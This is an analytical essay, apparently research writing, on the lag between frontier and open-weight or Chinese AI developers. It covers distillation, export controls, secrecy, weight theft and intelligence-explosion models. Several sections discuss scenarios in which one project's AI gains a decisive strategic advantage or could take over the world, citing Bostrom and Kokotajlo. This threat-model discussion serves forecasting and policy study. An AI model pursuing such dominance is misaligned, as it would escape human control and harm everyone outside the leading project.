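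A trend in the open-weight lag can depend on one skill. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking post on a company blog, extended the trend line for a single index and projected that the lag would reach zero around December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that exact day. *Prediction* also repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, and the average lag stayed at just under five months for the whole period. Much of the apparent convergence came from coding, where the lag had dropped from 15 months to one or two.

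| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight models | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| Artificial Analysis' index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | Nearly 10 months (December 2024) | 2 to 3.5 months (2026) |
| 18 benchmarks, in *Prediction* | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) |
| AISI's hacking tests | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
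| Eight private benchmarks | Smallest around January 2025 | 8 to 10 months (spring 2026) |

The starting date of a trend matters as much as the measure. On Artificial Analysis' index, the lag peaked in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind. On the private benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Moving the start of a trend from V3 to R1, a few weeks later, can therefore change the result from followers catching up to followers falling further behind.

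The same lag in months now means a larger gap in capability, because frontier models have improved faster since reasoning models appeared. A developer that stayed five months behind the frontier throughout would have gone from 2.5 points behind on Epoch AI's index to nearly six.

In the SemiAnalysis study *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) object to drawing a single trend line because each benchmark suits only the models of its time. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and choose different benchmarks for each. For the early-scaling era they used short word problems, general knowledge and single-function programs, which would reveal little about a 2026 model.

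They find the lag moves in cycles. One laboratory starts each era by jumping ahead with a new method, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Open-weight developers matched the first closed model of each era in half the time they took in the previous era.

The halving of catch-up time may not continue, since it rests on only two comparisons among three eras and on benchmarks the SemiAnalysis team chose partly by taste. Catch-up time also measures how long followers take to match the first model of each era, which closed developers have usually improved on by then. If followers take half as long but the frontier moves twice as fast, they are still just as far behind in capability when they match that first model.

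The evidence for the cycle itself is stronger, since R1 matched o1-preview within 130 days and Chinese developers then took 286 days to surpass o3. Because of this cycle, the average lag is a poor forecast of the lag just after a breakthrough. If the first AI to surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks depends on a new method, its developer's lead over open-weight rivals will probably start out longer than the average and last until those rivals work out the method or find another.

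## What lets followers catch up, and what slows them?

A developer that is behind rarely has to repeat all the leader's work. It can learn from the leader's announcements which goals are achievable, pick up methods from papers and new hires, and train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model. Chips are much harder to get, and a shortage of them is probably the biggest obstacle for followers.

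### Knowing that a result is possible

A rival that put most of its chips into reasoning would have been taking a large risk until September 2024, when OpenAI showed that the idea worked by releasing o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, because many people thought running a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Roger Bannister did it.

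Several developers followed OpenAI within months. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after o1-preview's release. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power to train as o1, though its figure for o1 is a rough guess. If training R1 took three months, DeepSeek had less than six weeks to develop and test the method. So unless the training was much shorter, DeepSeek was probably already working on reasoning models and mainly learned from OpenAI's success which approach to back.

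In biology, too, a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, working from little public information.

These cases may make copying look easier than it is, because failed attempts to reproduce a breakthrough get much less attention than successful ones. They also involve followers who already had most of the necessary skills. A developer without those skills gains much less from knowing that something can be done.

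### Papers and people

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), law professor Gilad Abiri argues that leads in AI can't last because software spreads so easily. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But that period ended in early 2025, when Chinese developers were unusually close. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives approximate ECI gaps of 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025 even though knowledge kept spreading.

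Published research helps the leader as well as its followers, so it doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. DeepSeek has described several of its methods in papers, including GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and the leading American companies can use them too. If a new method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power is still at a tenfold disadvantage. Some methods favour the leader. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, saves more computing power in large training runs than in small ones.

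Copying also takes time. If a follower learned everything about a new model on the day of its release and immediately began a three-month training run, the frontier would gain nearly four points on the ECI before the run finished, at its recent pace of 15 points a year. In practice, followers have to run many experiments first. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever they learn from others hasn't removed their need to experiment.

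People who change employers can bring knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral in France, but the leading companies also hire from smaller companies and universities, and they pay more. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore probably help the leading American companies keep up with one another more than they help Chinese developers catch up.

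### What a follower pays after six months

A follower can also benefit from waiting, because AI gets cheaper to use. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, costs fall about 3.6-fold in six months. If a batch of questions cost the leader $1,000, a follower paying the going rate six months later would get the same score for about $280.

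*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Individual cases can be far from the average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell more than 700-fold, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

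The price of using a model can fall without an equal fall in the cost of training one. A company can charge less by accepting a lower profit or by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In the second case, someone still had to pay for the large model.

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's computing power. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability fell 13-fold a year, the follower could train a match for the leader's current model in about 11 months. If it fell only 3-fold a year, the follower would have to wait 25 months. Chinese developers have usually caught up sooner than that, so either they had other help or their disadvantage in training was less than tenfold.

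Falling costs help leaders as well as followers. OpenAI made both models in the science example. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) notes that frontier models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance, and thinks this makes open-weight models less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear.

### Training on the leader's answers

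Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its original form, the weaker model (the student) learns to match the probability the stronger one (the teacher) gives each possible next word. Commercial services don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders collect the teacher's written answers and train the student to produce similar ones.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this as a way to reuse one expensive answer many times. The researchers warned that relying too much on this method, called distillation, could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

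How much ability the student gains depends on its size and on the test. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per word | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Other mathematics problems (MATH) | PhD-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 32 billion | 73% | 94% | 62% |
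| Qwen, 7 billion | 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

Even the smallest student scores close to its teacher on the MATH problems, but it shows very little learning on the science test, where guessing among four options would score 25%. A test that happens to suit a distilled model can therefore make it look much closer to the frontier than it is.

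Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer get the same performance across a broad range of tasks with several times less computing power, but doubts that it makes up for a tenfold shortage. The evidence is patchy. One of Epoch's examples is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation only partly explains that result.

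### Why copying brings a follower level but not ahead

Suppose the leader's model always solves 60 problems out of 100 and never solves the other 40. A follower's model that imitates it perfectly will solve the same 60. The leader's model produces no correct solutions to the other 40, so the follower's model has to learn those somewhere else. Meanwhile, the leader is working on its next model, which the follower can't copy until it comes out.

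Reinforcement learning makes copying harder still, because a model has to learn from its own attempts at problems. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert explains that producing these attempts uses most of the computing power, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a developer at the AI company Zyphra also treats distilled answers mostly as a starting point, with the large gains coming later from reinforcement learning.

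A student model can still overtake its teacher sometimes. If the teacher solves each problem in a set half the time, a follower that asks it each problem five times will get at least one correct solution to about 97% of them. The follower can then discard the wrong answers and train a student that is more reliable than the teacher. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A follower could also learn different skills from different companies' models.

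But a follower has to do its own training and find its own improvements to solve problems that no available model can solve even occasionally. Distillation can bring it close enough to the leader that this work has a chance of putting it ahead.

### The dispute over Chinese distillation

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy.

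China rejected the charges. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called distillation a common practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The foreign ministry credited China's progress to the country's own technological strength, Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

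AsiaOne quotes a US official who says the US government regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, and said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. The US and Chinese governments discussed the matter in July, when Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing definite.

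The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which has counted exchanges with Claude that it attributes to four of the companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. For comparison, one stage of Olmo 3's training used 20 billion. Lambert expects that DeepSeek's much smaller number of exchanges had a negligible effect.

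The Chinese companies that copied Claude most do not seem to have had the best models. Moonshot had the best open-weight model in late 2026, but Anthropic attributes more than eight times as many exchanges with Claude to Alibaba as to Moonshot. DeepSeek, with the fewest, was also among the leading Chinese developers. This is only weak evidence against the American view that copying is the main reason for Chinese progress, because the counts cover different periods, include only what Anthropic detected and leave out copying from other American companies' models.

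Release dates also limit how much distillation can explain. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies say Moonshot used outputs from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 appeared within six weeks of Fable 5's launch, so those outputs could have contributed only to the last part of K3's training. The agencies also link DeepSeek's distillation campaign to R1 and list GPT-5 among the campaign's targets, but GPT-5 came out more than six months after R1, so its outputs could have improved only later DeepSeek models.

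Distillation probably did help Chinese developers catch up, especially in skills such as writing software with AI agents, which several of the campaigns targeted. But the public evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause. SCSP wants stronger action against unauthorized distillation, yet accepts that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering.

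### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights would close the gap much faster than distillation, because the thief would get the leader's model, with all its abilities, without a training run. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model. It also couldn't learn how to build the next model from the weights alone, so it would soon fall behind again unless it could keep stealing.

Even so, a theft could matter a great deal, because a rival that stole the first AI capable of doing AI research could put copies of it to work at once. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions one criminal case, in which US prosecutors indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The number of such cases is a poor guide to how common theft is, because a company may not notice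 that someone has copied its files or may keep quiet about it.

Better security would make both model weights and ideas harder to steal. It matters more for weights than for most ideas, because rivals can often rediscover an idea but have no cheap way to reconstruct a large model's weights.

### Chips and export controls

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Its spending has since grown about fourfold a year, reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If a follower only doubled its budget each year, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to the follower's would also double each year.

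US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the best American AI chips, and on November 16, 2026, the US government announced it would tighten those controls. China's own chips are not yet a full substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares only two sites, so it doesn't show how far behind China is in total computing capacity.

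Chinese developers can get around the controls to some extent. They rent computing power abroad, and trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That is about a third of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, though chips keep working for years and Malaysia may not be the only route.

Distillation also makes up for some of the missing chips. A company that can't buy enough hardware to produce training data can pay to produce it with an American developer's model. Lambert thinks getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, and that limits on chip sales would therefore slow Chinese developers much more than limits on distillation.

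Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed roughly the same distance behind on Epoch AI's index, although tighter controls should increase the lag if chips matter this much. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the difference in computing power hasn't changed much either. It thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and that American spending on data centres could widen it. After that, the outcome depends on how quickly China learns to make better chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

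### Secrecy and restricted access

The leading companies no longer publish most of what would help a competitor. They also hide their models' reasoning, because a rival's model trained on it could learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, which Lambert attributes to fear of this kind of training, called distillation. The US agencies accuse DeepSeek of getting around such limits by asking models to describe their reasoning step by step.

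Developers may withhold evidence about AI progress to avoid helping their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could speed up other developers. Such redactions also make it harder for outsiders to judge how large Anthropic's lead is.

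So far, secrecy seems to have delayed followers by months rather than years. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek matched the preview version within months. But a method could stay secret longer if it is harder to infer from its results or takes more chips to test.

Releasing a model only to selected users keeps rivals from training on its answers (distillation), as long as all those users can be trusted. Restricting Claude Mythos Preview does not seem to have kept OpenAI from matching its hacking ability within about five months. Restricted access probably slows developers who depend on distillation more than it slows a company that can afford its own large training runs.

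A developer that wants to sell its model has fewer options. It can close suspicious accounts, but Anthropic linked about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax alone. Within a day of a new Claude model's release, MiniMax reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to it. The US agencies recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This would make the stolen material less useful, but a developer that misjudged an account would secretly be selling an honest customer a worse product.

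### Meta

Meta shows that money and chips aren't enough to keep up with the frontier. Export controls never kept it from buying American hardware, and it could read the same papers as everyone else and hire its rivals' staff. Yet one estimate based on the ECI put Meta five months behind the frontier when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and 19.5 months behind by February 2026.

Part of that increase built up over the ten months since Meta's previous major release, Llama 4. But Llama 4 was already more than nine months behind when it came out, nearly twice as long as Llama 3.1's lag. Llama 4 was a disappointment, and Meta responded by setting up a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and offering very high pay to researchers from other companies.

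By September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Meta third among AI developers. Meta had made up most of a year-and-a-half lag in about seven months. Its new staff and existing chips probably both helped, though we can't tell from one case how much each contributed. A developer with Meta's resources can evidently fall far behind through its own mistakes and then recover much faster than the lag alone would suggest. A smaller company that could afford to hire the same researchers might still lack the chips to test their ideas.

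### If leaders stopped releasing their best models

Followers could not distil the newest models, but they could still learn from the older or weaker ones on sale. If the leader sold only models six months behind its best, followers would be copying material six months older. *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing distillation altogether would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily. Independent companies would suffer most, while large technology companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own. Developers could also pay human experts to write training examples, which is slower and more expensive.

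Followers would still have other ways to catch up. Researchers could change employers, universities and open-weight developers would go on publishing, and chips would keep improving. Theft would become more attractive because it would be the only way to get the leader's best model.

If the leader announced its results, rivals would still learn what was possible. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published mathematical proofs by models that nobody outside the companies could use. A company that hid its results would give up the publicity, and one that kept its model entirely to itself would lose revenue that helps pay for its chips. Lambert doubts that any leading developer will stop selling access to its models soon.

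The lag would probably grow most for small companies that rely on distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be much less affected by one another's secrecy, since each has the chips and staff to look for the same improvements itself.

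## Would a lead grow or shrink once AI does the research?

People still direct most of the search for better AI. If AI took over all of it, every improvement to AI would also improve the researchers, and progress could become several times as fast. Faster progress alone wouldn't lengthen the leader's lead. It can turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in capability, but it can also let a rival make up those months in days. The outcome depends largely on when the rival speeds up.

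### The gap as progress made during the lead

If the follower retraces the leader's path after a fixed delay, the capability gap is the progress that the leader makes during its lead:

G(t) = S(t) − S(t − τ)

Here S(t) is the leader's capability on date t, and τ is its lead in time. The follower's capability is S(t − τ), the level the leader had reached τ earlier, and G(t) is the difference between the two levels. S can be measured in years of progress at the recent pace, each worth about 15 points on the ECI. A three-month lead today is a gap of 0.25 years of progress, or nearly four points.

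If research becomes ten times as fast for any developer whose AI reaches a certain level, a leader who is three months ahead will move ten times as fast as the follower for three months. After one month, the gap is a year of progress at the old pace. When the follower reaches the same level, the gap is 2.5 years, and it stays there because both now move at the same pace. The follower is still three months behind in calendar time. On the ECI, 2.5 years of progress is over 37 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and the best public model three years later.

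If the speed-up comes from published discoveries, both developers become ten times as fast on the same day. The capability gap is still 0.25 years of progress, but the follower can now cover it in 0.025 years, so the lead shrinks from three months to about nine days.

In both cases, the follower catches up if the leader reaches a ceiling, a level beyond which nobody can improve the software. The follower gets there three months or nine days later, depending on the case. A slowdown narrows the gap without closing it. If progress falls from ten times the old pace back to the old pace, a gap equal to 2.5 years of progress at that pace shrinks to 0.25 years over three months.

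### A rival that starts just behind

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a very short lead could be enough to leave a rival far behind. As Katja Grace summarizes the argument, a second project may begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence. Takeoff accelerates, so the leader is always improving faster than its rival.

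Watching the leader might not help a rival much. According to a reader called Larks in the discussion under Grace's summary, Bostrom thought a rival would need months to change its approach even if it could see the leader's code. Larks asked why the rival couldn't run that code at once. Another reader replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would lose, and that the code might be designed for different hardware. If progress were ten times faster than it has been recently, a rival that hesitated for two months would miss as much progress as recently took 20 months.

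Grace raised a different doubt, which is that the leader may have only a short lead when it reaches Bostrom's "crossover", the point after which the AI provides most of its own improvement. Before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. The leader's rivals will have been using many of the same discoveries.

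### Hoarded ideas

Secrecy can keep a leader's discoveries from speeding up its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, built an argument on this in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would get far enough ahead to be able to take over the world.

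Kokotajlo used a toy model to answer the objection that a winner would have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. In the model, several projects discover ideas at different rates. A project can publish an idea, which makes it available to everyone, or hoard it. Each project works with its own hoard plus everything public, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas, even if the others together discover more. If having more ideas also helps it find new ones, its advantage grows.

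He expected hoarding to work because people would still do the leaking and spying, so neither would become 10 to 100 times as fast. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still made its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States did. Investors could also keep an AI project going for years without much revenue, as Google's parent company was doing with DeepMind at the time.

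Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument because he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If a field produces 100 ideas a year, being 50 ideas ahead is a six-month lead. At 1,000 ideas a year, the same 50 ideas are an 18-day lead, and a six-month lead takes 500. He compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only a little and the time between them shrinks a lot.

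A tenfold speed-up illustrates the same distinction numerically. Let f be the share of each developer's progress that comes from its own secret work, with the rest coming from public discoveries. When the leader's AI reaches the level that triggers the speed-up, public research immediately becomes ten times as fast, but the follower's own research speeds up only when its AI reaches that level too. The follower starts 0.25 years of progress below that level and advances at 10(1 − f) + f, or 10 − 9f, times its earlier pace. It therefore reaches the level after 0.25 / (10 − 9f) years, which is also the leader's new lead.

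| Share of progress from secret work | Lead after the speed-up | Gap, in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 days | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 days | 0.27 |
| 50% | 17 days | 0.45 |
| 90% | 48 days | 1.3 |
| All | 91 days | 2.5 |

Even when each developer makes half of its progress in secret, the lead falls from three months to 17 days. The leading AI companies are secretive, which puts them nearer the bottom of the table, but departing staff, distillation and theft have much the same effect as publication if they spread advances to rivals quickly enough.

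The capability gap never shrinks in this example, however short the lead in time becomes. A reader of Kokotajlo's retraction asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and Kokotajlo answered that it might. If it does, he conceded more in the retraction than he needed to.

### Fizzle or explosion

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, examines whether AI progress would keep speeding up after AI took over all AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves AI software, even without more chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

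In the simplest example, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 50% more papers than the one before, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on. Together they last no more than eight months, so in theory the number of researchers becomes infinite within that time.

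If a second developer starts one month after the first, in the fizzle it is never more than one doubling behind, and most of the time it is level. In the explosion, the leader has 128 researchers after seven months and the follower has 16. Three days before the end of the eighth month, the leader has about 33,000 and the follower has 64, though it is still only one month behind. Bostrom's argument therefore works only in the explosion.

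Eth and Davidson reduce the question to the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Epoch AI's central estimates of r from past software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimization), 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image-recognition estimate, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, is the most relevant to modern AI. Eth and Davidson raise it because it mostly leaves out improvements in what AI can do, then lower it because researchers in those years also had more and more chips, which they wouldn't have in a software-only explosion. Their final range is 0.5 to 2, which allows either outcome.

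Even a fizzle could be fast at first. If software doubles in the first month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson think this might roughly match the pace of AI progress when they wrote, including the gains from new chips.

### How much progress, and how soon

Davidson and Houlden use a similar model to estimate how large an explosion would be. They start with their company of 30,000 AI experts and keep its number of chips constant. Four quantities determine the result.

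| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software research | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Diminishing returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last quantity, p, is the number of times the pace of research doubles when the number of researchers doubles. If p is 0.3, twice as many researchers make research only 23% faster. A p below 1 makes both acceleration and slowdown more gradual, and each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden also lower r in equal steps as software improves, until it reaches zero when software reaches its limits, so acceleration always ends eventually.

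Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of them, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made at least ten. In about 40%, it made three years of progress in four months. A year of progress here means a year of overall progress at the recent rate, from chips and software together. They attribute half of that progress to software, so with no new chips, three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software improvement.

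At the median values, nearly all the speed-up comes from the initial jump. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limits. An eightfold speed-up in software improvement makes overall progress only about four times as fast as before, because chips no longer contribute. If two developers follow the same path, a three-month lead becomes a gap of about one year of progress, or 15 points on the ECI. It would become the 2.5-year gap only if ten years of progress happened in one year, which Davidson and Houlden consider somewhat unlikely.

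In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, partly because Davidson and Houlden start that version further from the limits and with a higher r. In another version, developers must use some of their improvements to shorten training runs, which hardly changes the results.

How long a large lead can last depends partly on how far AI is from the limits of learning efficiency. Davidson and Houlden suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research will need between a hundred and a million times as much computation to learn as a person uses in a lifetime. They assume that better data and algorithms could make learning 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as a human's, though they admit that this involves a good deal of guesswork. At ten times the recent pace of progress, the leader would reach the limit in 7 to 19 months.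 Rivals with as many chips could then catch up.

Erdil and Barnett, two sceptics whom Davidson and Houlden cite, doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which Davidson and Houlden equate to one year of progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, an explosion, however short, could add at most about a year of progress to the lead.

### Would a shortage of chips stop it?

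Sceptics most often object that a fixed supply of chips for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. Davidson and Houlden's formula assumes that extra thinking always helps, but if thinking can't replace experiments, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and research chips from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company uses σ% more computing per employee. If σ is above 1, thinking and experiments can replace each other well enough for an intelligence explosion to be possible, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments limits research, however many AI researchers there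 are.

Their answer depends on how they count experiments. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computing power had become much cheaper compared with wages, but the largest models had grown so quickly that an experiment at their scale had become more expensive.

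The data are too weak to decide between the two results. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort both results if the true ratio changed.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. With efficient enough software, anyone with a laptop could run experiments on the scale of GPT-3. But this helps only if small experiments are enough. If each new method needs testing near the frontier, and developers use better software to build more capable models on the same chips, they can run no more frontier experiments than before.

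Their better reply is that researchers can often predict large results from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Whitfill and Wu include such extrapolation in their frontier model, but find that it doesn't change whether an explosion is possible unless AI researchers keep getting better at it. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early and choose more informative ones, though nobody has shown how much computing power this would save.

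Training a new model also takes time, often months. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can finish in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

### How much the estimates rest on

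Davidson and Houlden reach their median r of 1.2 by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because better software makes AI more capable as well as allowing more copies to run, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They cut it to 3 because chips for experiments stop increasing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer explore larger scales of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because research gets harder. A modest change in any one step could push r below 1, in which case progress would slow down instead of accelerating. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

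The data used to estimate r have problems too. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found substantial support for an r above 1 in several fields, but the uncertainty extends well below 1. Counts of published papers, a common stand-in for research effort, miss contributions from other fields and from universities. Ho and Whitfill think targeted experiments would settle more than further modelling.

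Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, questions whether r should be a single number. He argues that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, whereas the usual models assume that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. He therefore separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work that each chip does on those tasks.

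An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for the tasks that still need people. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45 and the returns to efficiency at 1.07, and an explosion requires each to exceed 1. An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. The simulations leave out shortages of chips for experiments and training, which could make an explosion less likely.

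Tadepalli also ends up close to 1, but this is not fully independent support for Davidson and Houlden. Both rely on some of the same research into the past efficiency of algorithms, so an error in that research would affect both.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms of something companies could measure, which is how much each additional ECI point increases research effort. In the data they use, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, and multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the ECI. Each additional point must therefore increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to keep progress accelerating. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point so far and is rising.

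Even if progress crosses that threshold, it may do so only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development more than others, which could produce growth spurts. If two processes each use half of a developer's computing power, and AI reduces one's share to almost nothing, the total falls only by about half. Progress then slows until AI can also improve the other process, and a follower catches up as it would if the leader had reached a ceiling.

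Whether r exceeds 1 matters less for a short lead than it may seem, because Davidson and Houlden's initial eightfold jump doesn't require r to be above 1. A leader that makes that jump three months before its rival can build up a gap of most of a year before the fizzle and explosion paths diverge much.

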